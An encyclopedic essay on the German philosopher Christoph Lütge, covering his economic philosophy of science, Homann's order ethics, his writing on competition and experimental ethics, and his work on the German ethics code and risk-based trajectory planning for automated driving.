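# Christoph Lütge: from philosophy of science to TU Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence

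## Training in philosophy of science and the years with Karl Homann, to 2010

Christoph Lütge (born 1969) is a German philosopher who has held the Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since 2010 and has directed its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence since 2019. Much of his work develops order ethics, the view that a competitive society must secure morality mainly through shared rules and incentives because competitors can exploit individual goodwill.

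Lütge trained in philosophy of science before he turned to ethics. According to his CV on TUM's website, he studied philosophy, business administration and computer science at Braunschweig, Göttingen and Paris from 1990 to 1996. He earned two master's degrees, one in philosophy and one in business administration and computer science, which German universities teach together as *Wirtschaftsinformatik* (business informatics). In 1997 he was a visiting scholar at the University of Pittsburgh's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, and in 1998 he held a research fellowship at the University of California, San Diego. Around these stays he did graduate work in Berlin and Braunschweig, and in 1999 he received a doctorate with the highest distinction from the technical university in Braunschweig.

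Lütge's thesis asked what economics can contribute to a naturalistic philosophy of science. Naturalism here means that philosophy has no privileged position above the sciences and should learn from their methods and findings. Gerhard Vollmer, who supervised the thesis, had defended that position at length. The second examiner, Nicholas Rescher, had analysed inquiry in terms of costs and returns in his book *Cognitive Economy* (1989). Karl Homann (born 1943), who suggested the topic, took up a chair in philosophy and economics at LMU Munich in 1999. Lütge joined him there as an assistant professor the same year.

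### Economics as a tool for studying science

Lütge published a revised version of the thesis two years later as *Ökonomische Wissenschaftstheorie* ("economic philosophy of science"). In it, Lütge (2001) gives two reasons for bringing economics into philosophy of science. First, philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and Larry Laudan were looking for a reply to sociologists of science who sought to unmask all knowledge as a social construction, and economics offered them a general theory of rational choice that had already worked in other disciplines. Second, since Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, philosophers had loosened the fixed criteria they once used to tell good science from bad, which left room for weighing costs against benefits.

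The book starts with the single scientist, who weighs money, time and reputation, and also costs in knowledge. Under enough pressure, Lütge argues, scientists will keep a theory in the face of contrary findings and suspend nearly every methodological standard they profess. One of his examples shows what he hoped to gain from economists. The physicist Max Planck had remarked that a new theory wins because the supporters of the old one die. Lütge cites studies of evolutionary biology, plate tectonics and chemistry in which age had little or no influence on whether scientists accepted a new theory, and he concludes that Planck was wrong. (He adds in a note that an older study did find an effect, though a small one.)

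For Lütge, economics is properly about situations in which several people's choices affect one another, above all dilemma structures such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. A scientist working alone, like Robinson Crusoe, has scarce resources but no conflicts of interest. Lütge looks for dilemma structures in an 1830s quarrel over the age of the rock strata in Devon, which the historian Martin Rudwick had reconstructed in detail. At one point the geologist Henry De la Beche refused to let his rival Roderick Murchison examine his fossils. Lütge uses a table to show that each researcher does best by closing his own collection while the other's stays open, but that both do better if both collections are open than if both are closed. Murchison threatened to raise the matter at the next meeting of the Geological Society, and De la Beche, worried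 about his reputation, gave way. Lütge reads the founding of scientific societies in general as a response to this kind of dilemma, and he finds the same order of payoffs in plagiarism and in polemics that damage a young discipline's standing.

The race for priority is also a dilemma, but Lütge would keep it because the public gets its knowledge sooner. Only the first discoverer earns the credit, so rival teams work hard on the same problem, although they would be more comfortable dividing the work. In Devon, the rivalry ended in the discovery of a new geological formation, the Devonian, through a theory that none of the opponents had held at the start.

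These arguments are suggestive but unproven. Lütge ranks the payoffs in his tables without measuring them, and in the plagiarism case he grants that Rudwick's account leaves it unclear which institution prevented conflict. He also warns that economics is probably the wrong discipline for anyone who wants a realistic picture of how theories change, since its assumptions serve the design of institutions. That is a fair defence, but it means his approach has to be judged by the institutions it helps design, and the book only begins to develop these.

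A naturalist who recommends better rules must say what makes them better without appealing to any higher standpoint. Lütge devoted an early paper, *Das Normativitätsproblem in der naturalistischen Wissenschaftstheorie*, to this problem. In the book he answers it by drawing on the economist James Buchanan, who distinguished the rules of a game from players' moves within them. People rarely agree on outcomes, because somebody always comes off worse, but they agree more easily on rules, because nobody knows in advance how a rule will affect them in each case. Lütge holds that a naturalist may derive norms only from what everyone can accept at the level of rules. He applies this to science in stages, with the public leaving questions of method to scientists, who leave most of them to the leading figures in their field. In the Devon affair there were about ten such figures.

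Lütge restated the programme for English readers in *Saving Science from Science Studies*, which again takes consensus as the basis of norms and gives philosophers the task of analysing dilemmas and designing institutions to deal with them. The philosopher Uskali Mäki counted him among the contributors to a "growing industry" of using economics in the philosophy of science. Little in the method is specific to science. Homann had developed it for society at large, and it becomes a theory of business ethics when applied to firms instead of scientists.

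### Homann's argument: morality in the rules

Homann starts from a competitive firm that takes on a cost for moral reasons while its rivals avoid it, for example by paying for cleaner production or refusing to bribe officials. The firm loses business to them, and if the difference in costs is large enough, it leaves the market. Other managers can foresee this, and even those who would gladly behave well have reason to fear that somebody will exploit them, so they do not go first. The bad result can therefore arise without bad people. Homann argues that morality in a competitive economy belongs in rules that bind every competitor at once, so that no firm loses its place in the market by behaving decently.

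He uses the term "order framework" for these formal and informal rules, from laws to industry codes, within which people and firms compete. Teaching slides from the Universität des Saarlandes reproduce his best-known formula, that the systematic place of business ethics is the order framework. The slides contrast it with the view, which they associate with Milton Friedman, that ethical and economic reasoning cannot be combined.

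In a hypothetical example of this mechanism, two factories draw water from the same river and pollute it, and each can install a filter at its own expense. If both do, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 1. If only one does, it earns 0 because it bears the cost alone, and the other earns 4 because it gets cleaner water without paying for a filter.

| | No fine: A earns, B earns | Fine of 2: A earns, B earns |
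|---|---|---|
| Both fit a filter | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A fits one | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Only B fits one | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither fits one | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without a fine, factory A earns 1 more by not fitting a filter, whatever B does. It earns 4 rather than 3 if B fits one, and 1 rather than 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so neither fits a filter and each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had fitted one.

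Moral appeals do not help unless they persuade everyone at the same time, which Lütge calls a weak hope. If they persuade only A's owner, A's payoff drops to 0 and B's rises to 4. Homann calls what happens to those who change first "the erosion of morality through moralising."

The state could now charge 2 to any factory without a filter. If B fits one, A then earns 3 with a filter and 2 without. If B doesn't, A earns 0 with a filter and loses 1 without. Each factory now does best by fitting a filter, whatever its rival does. Both fit one and earn 3, and neither pays the fine. Each also has a selfish reason to welcome the law, because its earnings rise from 1 to 3.

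Rogowski and Rechnitzer (2023), in *Karl Homann aus Perspektive kohärentistischer Wirtschaftsethik*, explain what Homann leaves to the individual conscience. He extends the old legal principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so that it also covers what competition makes ruinous. In his view, a norm binds a person only where institutions make it bearable to follow. He replaces heroic sacrifice with a duty to invest in changing the conditions so that moral conduct is to everyone's advantage.

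Some dilemmas should not be removed. If the two firms were sellers facing the same numbers, and each chose between holding its price high and undercutting the other, both would welcome a rule that punished undercutting. Such a rule would create a cartel, which the law forbids in order to keep sellers in their dilemma for the benefit of buyers. Homann, like Buchanan, leaves the decision about whether to remove a dilemma to the agreement of the citizens.

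### Who makes the rules, and who keeps them?

An obvious objection is that someone must want to make the rules and someone must be willing to keep them, so the theory seems to depend on the goodwill it was meant to do without. Lütge himself raises the problem of making the rules. If appeals do not move firms, they should not move politicians either, so further rules are needed to give politicians the right incentives, and so on upwards. Buchanan accepts this regress and ends it at the most abstract principles of a constitution, on which nearly everyone can agree. Homann thinks that change can begin lower down. Politicians and voters often see pollution, for instance, as a plain conflict between profit and conscience. An economist can show them that people are collectively harming themselves, and can draft an arrangement under which all sides gain, so that supporting it requires no sacrifice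 and therefore no special virtue.

This reply is good for the two factories, since each gains 2 from the law and needs only to understand the table. It is less convincing when someone profits from the existing rules, because that person will have to be compensated or outvoted. Campaigning for a law also costs money, and each factory would prefer that the other pay, so the same dilemma arises over the campaign.

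The rules have to be enforced. A factory gains 1 by leaving out the filter and is fined 2 if caught, so a polluter who cares only about average earnings will comply only if the chance of being caught is above one half. The inspector must also refuse bribes, and so must anyone paid to watch the inspector. Homann's reply greatly reduces how much honesty the arrangement requires, but it is hard to see how it could remove the need for honesty entirely.

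Game theorists have also pointed out that many real situations are not prisoner's dilemmas. If a lone polluter in the example earned 2 instead of 4, each factory would fit a filter as long as it expected the other to do the same. A credible promise might then be enough, without a fine. Lütge concedes the point in a note and says that Homann uses the prisoner's dilemma only as a model case. But someone then has to check whether a given situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and Rogowski and Rechnitzer doubt that Homann's school does so. They draw on a review of research into dilemmas in health care, which covers only that sector. The studies in Homann's tradition all inferred from theory alone that a dilemma was present, while researchers who gathered evidence often found that the concept fitted poorly and that incentives were a lesser part of the problem. Rogowski and Rechnitzer still want to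 keep Homann's approach as one tool among several, and Rogowski wrote his doctorate at TUM on applying order ethics to scarce health care.

### The joint books and the posts to 2010

Lütge's role in the school during the Munich years was largely to collect, explain and extend Homann's ideas. In 2003 he edited a volume of Homann's papers, *Anreize und Moral* ("incentives and morality"). The following year the two men published the textbook *Einführung in die Wirtschaftsethik* ("introduction to business ethics"), which reached a third edition in 2013. It is a short course for students, with a main text of under 130 pages, and was not the school's founding text. Schramm (2017) calls a book that Homann wrote with Franz Blome-Drees in 1992 a "classic".

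*Einführung in die Wirtschaftsethik*, by Homann and Lütge, opens with the conflict between competition and morality and presents the division between rules and moves as its classical solution. It then formalizes the problem as a dilemma structure, explains why some dilemmas are welcome, and discusses the moral quality of the market economy and the case for social policy. The second half covers the individual company, starting from incomplete contracts, since no agreement can provide for every event. Where the written rules don't cover a situation, a firm's reputation and the trust of its partners become worth money, and a company may have good reason to do more than the law requires. The examples include environmental protection, the fight against corruption and the German system of codetermination, which gives employees a say in running companies. This half shows that Homann and Lütge did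 not leave ethics to the legislator alone.

The last chapter deals with globalisation, an awkward subject for anyone who locates morality in the rules. Firms compete across borders, but most laws apply only within one country, so a firm can move to wherever the laws are least demanding. With Homann and the philosopher Peter Koslowski, Lütge edited a collection on the subject in 2005, *Wirtschaftsethik der Globalisierung*, and an English counterpart, *Globalisation and Business Ethics*, in 2007. A year later he and three colleagues published a *Festschrift* in Homann's honour.

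He pursued the same theme in his habilitation, the German qualification after the doctorate that traditionally opens the way to a full professorship. He completed it in philosophy at LMU in 2005 with a thesis on the normative foundations of modern societies under globalisation, and returned to the subject in his 2007 book on what holds a society together. He also lectured in economics at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in 2001 and was a visiting professor at Venice International University in 2003.

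In 2007 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, granted him a Heisenberg Fellowship, an award for scholars who are qualified for a chair but do not yet have one. He then worked as an acting professor, temporarily filling vacant chairs. From 2007 to 2008 he taught management, business ethics and social change at the private university of Witten/Herdecke, and from 2008 to 2010 he taught philosophy at Braunschweig, where he had taken his doctorate.

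Accounts differ on when he left LMU. TUM dates his assistant professorship there from 1999 to 2010, which overlaps with both acting posts. The bookseller Alibris gives 2007 as the end date on its author page, *Christoph Luetge*. Both could be right if he kept the position while on leave, though neither account mentions leave.

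## The Chair of Business Ethics at TU Munich and his theory of order ethics, from 2010

In August 2010 TUM appointed Lütge to a new endowed chair, a professorship that a donor pays for, at least at first. The donor was Peter Löscher, then chief executive of the engineering company Siemens, who had taken over in 2007 during a bribery scandal. Löscher gave €1.76 million of his own money, according to TUM's press release on the appointment, *Ethik der Ökonomie dringt in die Ausbildung an der TU München vor* (2010).

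The university placed the chair in its School of Education, a new faculty for teacher training and educational research, and later affiliated it with the School of Management as well. Lütge was to teach economists, engineers, scientists and medical students as well as future teachers. Homann came to the opening that December, where Lütge thanked him for helping to build up the chair, according to TUM's *Feier anlässlich der Eröffnung des neuen Peter Löscher-Stiftungslehrstuhls für Wirtschaftsethik* (2010). TUM describes the chair's subject, which is close to Homann's, as the conditions for ethical behaviour in a globalised and pluralistic world. This means studying the order framework and its incentives and recommending how to design institutions.

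### What holds a society together

Lütge's most ambitious book of these years grew out of the one he had published in German in 2007. In the English version, *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus* (Luetge 2015; his English publications spell the name without the umlaut), he asks what keeps a modern society stable when its members no longer share a religion or a way of life. Many philosophers think citizens must not only obey the rules but also share some virtue, view or capacity that takes them beyond self-interest, which Lütge calls a moral surplus. He argues that mutual advantage can keep such a society stable without one.

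Lütge tests whether society needs each theory's surplus and whether the surplus, if people have it, will last when incentives work against it. He finds that every surplus he examines fails one test or the other, with a partial exception for the one proposed by the British game theorist Ken Binmore.

The American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs. He later argued that citizens with very different outlooks could each endorse such principles for their own reasons, in an "overlapping consensus". Shibata (2021) sets out Lütge's reading of Rawls in *オルドヌンク倫理学の哲学的基礎・近年の新展開とその理論的課題*, a Japanese study of the foundations of order ethics. Lütge grants that Rawls wants to reconcile opposing views and does not claim to stand above them. But he objects that the consensus still contains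 a conception of justice that Rawls reached by leaving out everybody's actual interests, and that no law or sanction guarantees it. Real citizens know what they own, so they need what Rawls calls a sense of justice.

Suppose a builder pays all her taxes because she thinks the system is fair, while a rival pays his workers in cash and underbids her by a tenth. She may stay honest after losing one contract, but if she loses contracts every year, she has to copy her rivals or close, like Homann's decent firm. Lütge (2004) had made the general point in a newspaper essay, *Zum Vorteil aller*. He accepts that people have a sense of justice and asks how long it can survive bad experiences. He argues that people who repeatedly feel exploited must and will adapt to their competitors. So the surplus fails the test of stability. It may also fail the test of necessity, because regular tax inspections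 would make the rival pay his taxes whether or not he cared about justice.

This is a strong argument against relying on the sense of justice alone, but Rawls didn't do that. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he held that even a well-ordered society needs some coercion, partly so that honest people can be confident that others are paying too. The builder's story shows that a sense of justice needs enforcement behind it, but not whether enforcement could work among people who had no sense of justice.

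Lütge objects to Jürgen Habermas on similar grounds. Habermas separates strategic reasoning, in which people try to get their way, from communicative reasoning, in which they try to convince one another and can be moved by the better argument. Lütge counts this "rational motivation" as a surplus because it goes beyond incentives and interests. A negotiator who gives way to good arguments will do badly against one who only pretends to.

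The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier is closer to Lütge, since he too starts from self-interest. Gauthier argues that people who want the most for themselves have reason to show restraint and keep their agreements. But they must do so voluntarily, because he regards sanctions as a political solution rather than a moral one. Lütge thinks this leaves honest people open to exploitation, and that only rules can protect them. Gauthier's answer was that people can often tell who is trustworthy and cooperate only with those who are. That sounds right for people in the same village, but much less plausible for a company dealing with a supplier on another continent.

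In the book, Lütge finds a surplus even in the theory of James Buchanan, from whom he took the distinction between rules and moves. He exempts only Binmore, and only in part. Luetge, Armbrüster and Müller (2015) nevertheless stress in *Order Ethics* how little Buchanan assumes. Buchanan tries to explain how law and property could arise among unequal, self-interested people without assuming a veil of ignorance or inner moral norms.

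Binmore's surplus is empathy, by which he means the ability to see a situation from somebody else's position, without necessarily caring about that person. In *Wirtschaftsethik im institutionellen Paradigma*, a review of one of Lütge's German books, Armin Müller (2012) points out that empathy is the only human quality Binmore's theory requires. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so each has to work out what the other expects. A selfish driver needs this ability as much as a kind one, and nobody gains an advantage by losing it. Lütge and colleagues value Binmore's theory for problems like this, in which people must settle on one of several stable arrangements. Empathy presumably passes only in part, because it is equally useful to a swindler, who also has to know what his victim expects.

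### Rules that everyone gains from

Lütge and colleagues argue that without shared values, a rule can be judged only by whether each person can expect to benefit from it in the long run and can therefore consent to it. In his 2004 essay, Lütge writes that it makes no difference whether people follow the rules for profit or because of the Ten Commandments, as long as those who break them are punished.

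Luetge and colleagues give the example of a company owner who thinks he has done his duty by making a profit and paying taxes. A local group believes that he also owes the town a day-care centre, so that mothers can return to work. A utilitarian would choose whichever outcome produced the most benefit overall, but neither side has any reason to judge its own convictions by utilitarian standards. Luetge and colleagues argue that the American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee face the same problem, because they settle some disputes by appealing to "hypernorms", basic principles that nobody has agreed to. An order ethicist would look for a new rule that leaves both sides better off. Local employers might, for instance, share the cost of the centre and get experienced staff back.

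This standard is hard to meet because anyone who expects to lose can withhold consent. Luetge and colleagues describe a society that has agreed only on a minimal state. One member proposes banning the organ trade but fails to convince the others, so the trade stays legal. Luetge and colleagues reply that proposals for new rules can come from philosophy, art and literature as well as from economics. This allows more proposals, but each one still needs everyone's consent.

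They also limit the theory to situations in which all sides can gain. Where one person's gain is always another's loss, they say, somebody will have to call for sharing and sacrifice, and they doubt that such calls work. Lütge uses the same distinction to explain why older moralists condemned interest and the pursuit of wealth. In an economy without growth, a person could become rich only at other people's expense. He concludes that an ethics of moderation has no place in a growing economy and could have catastrophic consequences there. This conclusion is too hasty, because growing economies still contain conflicts over things that nobody can make more of, such as land in a crowded city, and by Lütge's own account moderation has a point in these cases.

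Rules are also sometimes missing, above all in international trade. Companies in general profit when poor countries prosper, but each would prefer that its rivals pay for building better institutions there, so they face another dilemma. Luetge and colleagues advise them to form associations and bind themselves jointly. They cite the oil industry, as described by Ingo Pies, another of Homann's former students, and his co-workers. Oil companies had treated ethics purely as a cost, but then committed themselves to environmental and social standards and supported an initiative to make payments in the industry more transparent. Luetge and colleagues concede that rules proposed by companies may weaken public institutions by giving governments less reason to reform, but they defend such rules as better than none.

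### Competition and its limits

Lütge gave his inaugural lecture in May 2011 on whether enterprise and competition are a "motor of morality" (TUM, *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung*, 2011). He wrote about the subject at length in *Ethik des Wettbewerbs* (2014) and expanded the book for an English edition, *The Ethics of Competition* (2019). A Japanese translation followed in 2020. He had been a guest professor in Kyoto and Taipei in 2015.

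He explained the core of his position in *Die Moral in der Marktwirtschaft* (2011), an interview with the university's research magazine, Faszination Forschung. He argues that competition has ethical value of its own because it produces innovations and spreads good solutions quickly, and he complains that most people think of ethics as something that restrains the market from outside. He credits the growth of the past two centuries with paying for medicine and with much of the fall in child mortality. In the 2004 essay, he had even called competition a new and more effective form of charity.

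Lütge likes to use Shell's Malampaya project in the Philippines as an example in lectures. While building a pipeline there in 2000, the company accepted extra costs in the tens of millions out of regard for the environment and the claims of indigenous people, although the law did not require it. Lütge is content with such conduct whatever the motive, though critics often say that companies do it only for their image. He thinks that customers and the public now reward good conduct more than they did twenty years earlier. The case shows that a large company can afford to do more than the law requires, but it is weaker evidence that competition caused Shell's restraint. A small firm with thin margins could hardly have done the same.

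Lütge says that competition without rules tends to become unproductive and that companies may form monopolies and cartels. He therefore separates capitalism from competition. In his view, a company that tries to suppress competition acts unethically, and a form of capitalism that ends in monopoly has to be changed through its rules. He argues that some prohibitions even increase freedom, since a ban on cartels among electricity or gas suppliers gives customers more choice. He rejects calls for less competition as a cure for high executive pay or environmental scandals, and would instead redirect competition with better rules.

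Müller's review is mainly about how far this leads to particular policies. The book he reviews, *Wirtschaftsethik ohne Illusionen* (2012), collects thirteen of Lütge's essays from 2002 to 2010. Müller finds the philosophical chapters convincing, including the criticism of Rawls and Habermas. He is much less impressed by the chapters on current affairs, in which Lütge opposes minimum wages, defends high pay for managers and favours funded pensions. He calls some of this superficial polemic, notably a chapter that accuses Germans, without much evidence, of hostility to business.

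Müller's best counterexample is the German law on renewable energy, which guaranteed producers a price for their electricity. He considers it the most successful instrument of German environmental policy, although it suspended the market. The example is a stronger objection to Lütge's politics than to his theory, because a guaranteed price is the kind of rule that order ethics recommends, one that changes everybody's incentives at once. It suggests that someone could accept the whole theory and still oppose most of the policies that Lütge derives from it.

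Müller also objects that Lütge never examines what he means by self-interest and incentives, and in practice uses a narrow, textbook-economics version of both. Lütge had answered this in principle in 2004, when he asked economists to count health, leisure and a good life as advantages along with money. But the more things count as advantages, the harder it is to predict what people will do under a given rule, and a sense of fairness might itself count as one.

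### Moral feeling in the laboratory

Experiments can investigate whether moral feelings survive bad experiences, and Lütge was among the first ethicists to use them, according to the World Forum for Ethics in Business. In 2014 he edited *Experimental Ethics: Toward an Empirical Moral Philosophy* with Hannes Rusch and Matthias Uhl. According to TUM, experiments can help clarify moral intuitions and support ethical decisions. They supplement the older philosophical methods.

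The public-goods game, which *Faszination Forschung* explains alongside the interview, is the experiment most directly relevant to order ethics. Players receive money and may keep it or pay it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing.

Four players have 10 francs each. If all of them pay in everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 francs and each receives 20. If one keeps his money, the other three put in 30, the pot grows to 60, and everyone receives 15, which leaves the free rider with 25. In the experiments, players at first paid in about half their money, then gradually stopped as they noticed free riders. The economist Ernst Fehr let players spend one franc after each round to fine a free rider three francs, and in these games people kept contributing. In the example, two players who each spent a franc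 would cut the free rider's 25 francs to 19, less than the 20 he would have had by paying in.

These results fit Lütge's theory well up to a point, since cooperation broke down without sanctions and lasted with them. But each player who punishes ends up with 14 francs instead of 15, and someone who cared only about money would accept that loss only if she expected to recover it in later rounds. The sanctions may therefore have depended on players angry enough at unfairness to give up money, which looks very much like a moral surplus.

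Asked about such games in the interview, Lütge agrees that they reveal a real sense of fairness. But he points out that the sums are small, and he doubts that anyone would rely on fairness when the survival of a business is at stake. That doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to the experiments on cooperation that Lütge and colleagues cite as confirmation that moral norms erode when others exploit those who keep them.

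Shibata adds a more troublesome finding from the American economist Samuel Bowles. When nurseries began to fine parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents doubled. Apparently the parents had felt guilty before, and the fine let them pay for the delay with a clear conscience. In another experiment Bowles discusses, players could win a bonus for contributing the most to a common fund, but they contributed about the same amount whether the bonus was high, low or absent. Bowles still thinks that incentives often work, but he argues that they can displace existing moral motives. Lütge could fairly say that a late parent, unlike an honest builder, has no rival who will drive her out of business. Even so, the nursery result is a problem for a theory that predicts sanctions will protect morality, because the fine weakened it.

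Lütge has also studied related questions in his own laboratory work. In 2016, he and Rusch published a study on whether coordination, as between the two drivers, spills over into cooperation when people could gain by cheating. The same year, he, Johanna Jauernig and Uhl studied how competition leads people to punish winners and losers. The second subject is awkward for a defender of competition, and Jauernig's doctoral thesis at the chair is subtitled "An Inquiry into the Dark Side of Competition".

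### The textbook with Uhl

Lütge and Uhl brought these strands together in a textbook, *Wirtschaftsethik* (2018), which Oxford University Press published in an expanded English version in 2021 as *Business Ethics: An Economically Informed Perspective*. *Wirtschaftsethik* begins with the choice between sharing wealth and increasing it, and with virtues that have counterproductive results when people practise them individually. Lütge and Uhl define their subject as ethics with an economic method. They also give a good deal of space to what companies can do themselves, and treat company ethics partly as risk management. Lütge and colleagues had already explained that this makes commercial sense because stricter laws and watchful campaign groups have made wrongs such as child labour and corruption expensive.

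Shibata doubts that this part of the theory fits with the rest. Order ethics evaluates rules by how a perfectly rational, self-interested person would respond to them. But company ethics, as Lütge explains it, depends on incomplete contracts, which Shibata associates with people whose foresight is limited. The conflict is probably less serious than he thinks. Lütge and colleagues also call a contract incomplete when it is too difficult or expensive to establish whether it has been kept, and two perfectly rational partners could have that problem.

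His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that order ethics has produced few concrete rules even though it emphasizes them. He sees no engagement with mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for self-interested participants and has shaped auctions of radio frequencies.

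## Advice to governments and the ethics of driverless cars, from 2016

In 2016, Alexander Dobrindt, then Germany's transport minister, appointed Lütge to a federal Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to help write ethical guidelines for cars that take over the driving from people. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the motorists' association ADAC, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They began work that September and presented a report with twenty rules in June 2017.

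### The federal code

The commission first had to decide whether such cars belonged on public roads, and held that the state should license them only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It accepted some remaining risk if the cars clearly reduce harm overall. It also said they should drive defensively so that hard choices seldom arise.

When an accident is unavoidable, protecting human life comes first. Manufacturers must program a car to hit a parked van or an animal if that can spare a person. The commission thought nobody could write a satisfactory instruction in advance for choosing between one human life and another. Under German law, a driver who swerves and kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, though a court may find that he was not to blame. A judge reaches that verdict afterwards and about a single case, and the commission doubted that a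 programmer could turn it into a general rule.

The code forbids software to distinguish between possible victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. But participants in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected about 40 million decisions on crash dilemmas, generally preferred to spare the young. The commission had constitutional grounds for overriding such preferences, since German law gives every human life the same dignity.

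The code forbids offsetting victims against one another and forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it. Yet it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, a point on which the commission admitted it had not fully agreed. The two positions are compatible if timing matters. Steering into a bystander to save two passengers sacrifices a particular person, whereas software that lowers the expected number of injuries on every journey, before anyone knows who would be hurt, can benefit every road user, as order ethics requires of a rule.

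The Technical University of Munich credits the commission with the first ethical guidelines for automated driving. Lütge introduced them to English readers in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

German lawmakers adopted the core of the code four years later. Since July 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed cars without a driver in approved areas, as long as a person supervises them from a distance. Their accident-avoidance systems must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, they must give human life the highest priority, and they may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. But parliament left out the code's sentence about the number of people harmed, so it is unclear whether the act lets software endanger one person to spare two. Lütge discussed the new law with Alexander Kriebitz and Raphael Max in a 2022 article subtitled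 "Why Ethics Still Matters".

### From the trolley problem to the ethics of risk

Public debate about driverless cars has often started from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The person at the switch knows exactly what each choice will do, but a car's software can almost never predict outcomes with certainty. When a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches, for example, moving left lowers the risk to the cyclist and raises it for the people in the car and the lorry. Probably nobody will be hurt, but the car's position on the road affects how the risk is divided among them.

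In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler, Johannes Betz, Lütge and Markus Lienkamp argue that engineers should turn to the ethics of risk, the study of how to impose and distribute chances of harm fairly. They want software to apply it on every journey as well as in emergencies. The trolley problem then becomes an extreme case in which each probability is zero or one. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp note in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that an expert group of the European Commission also treated dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management.

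Risk in this approach is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A collision with a probability of 10 in a million and a harm of 0.5 is thus a risk of 5 in a million. Lütge and his co-authors combine three principles for sharing risk:

- The Bayes principle favours the route with the lowest total risk, whoever bears it.
- The equality principle favours the route on which people's risks differ least.
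- The maximin principle gives priority to the worst-off and goes back to Rawls, whose theory of justice Lütge had criticised on other grounds.

Suppose a car can take either of two routes past three road users. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person, in a million | 1, 1, 6 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Total risk | 8 | 9 |
| Average risk (Bayes) | 2.67 | 3 |
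| Average difference between two people (equality) | 3.33 | 0 |
| Highest risk to one person | 6 | 3 |

Route A is better by the Bayes principle, but Route B is better by the equality principle and halves the highest risk that anybody bears. If the software adds the two averages with equal weight, A scores 6 and B scores 3, so it chooses B, the route with the lower score. It would choose A only if the designer gave total risk more than ten times the weight of equality.

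Geisslinger and colleagues apply the maximin principle to the greatest possible harm, whatever its probability, and not to the greatest risk, so it does not always favour B. Suppose every possible collision on route A would happen at low speed and cause a harm of 0.1. The third person's risk of 6 in a million then means a 60-in-a-million chance of a minor accident. On route B the car passes one person at speed, with a 6-in-a-million chance of a collision whose harm is 0.5. That person's risk is only 3 in a million, but the maximin principle favours A because its worst accident is milder. "Priority for the worst-off" can therefore favour either route, depending on whether "worst-off" means facing the greatest risk or the greatest possible harm.

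It is also unclear which route Lütge's own theory would favour. If everyone were equally likely to be any of the three people over many journeys, each would face an average risk of 2.67 on route A and 3 on route B, so everyone would have reason to consent to A. But in practice, someone who always cycles may be the third person every time, and would have good reason to refuse A.

### A planner built on these ideas

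In a later study, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, Lütge's co-authors on the earlier paper, turned the approach into working software for planning a car's path. Lütge was not an author of this study, but the Munich institute he directs supplied funding.

The software works in four steps and then starts again for the next moment:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on each one.
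2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level.
3. It gives each path in the highest available level a cost, which combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost.

The second step could rule out overtaking a cyclist if the car can wait behind. In the example of the three road users, a ceiling of 5 in a million would exclude route A as long as B was available. The ceiling cannot be zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move. If no path is valid, the software evaluates only risk, not comfort or progress.

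Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm by using American accident records to calculate how likely a collision is to cause serious injury. They considered mass, speed, collision angle and the part of the vehicle struck, with separate calculations for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Under their formula, a head-on collision between a one-tonne car and a nine-tonne lorry, each travelling at 10 metres per second, changes the car's velocity by 18 metres per second and the lorry's by 2. In keeping with the federal code, they did not consider age, sex or quality of life.

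The greatest possible harm is a number between 0 and 1, while most risks are tiny, so Geisslinger and colleagues raise that harm to a power to bring it down to a similar scale. The size of the power matters greatly. With a power of 20, a harm of 0.5 shrinks to about one in a million, but a harm of 0.9 shrinks only to 0.12, which would far outweigh every other consideration.

Geisslinger and colleagues also add a responsibility principle, which gives a person's risk less weight in the total if that person helped to create the danger. The software works out where each road user could lawfully be within the next few seconds. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user may bear responsibility for it. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because of the mass they bring into traffic. The reduction never reaches 100 per cent, because the software would then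 ignore the person's safety.

This principle is harder to reconcile with the federal code. The principle takes account of people's conduct, which is not among the personal features the code lists. But Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. The ban on using age similarly prevents the software from making allowances for a small child who runs into the road.

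Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and with a standard planner that ignores risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

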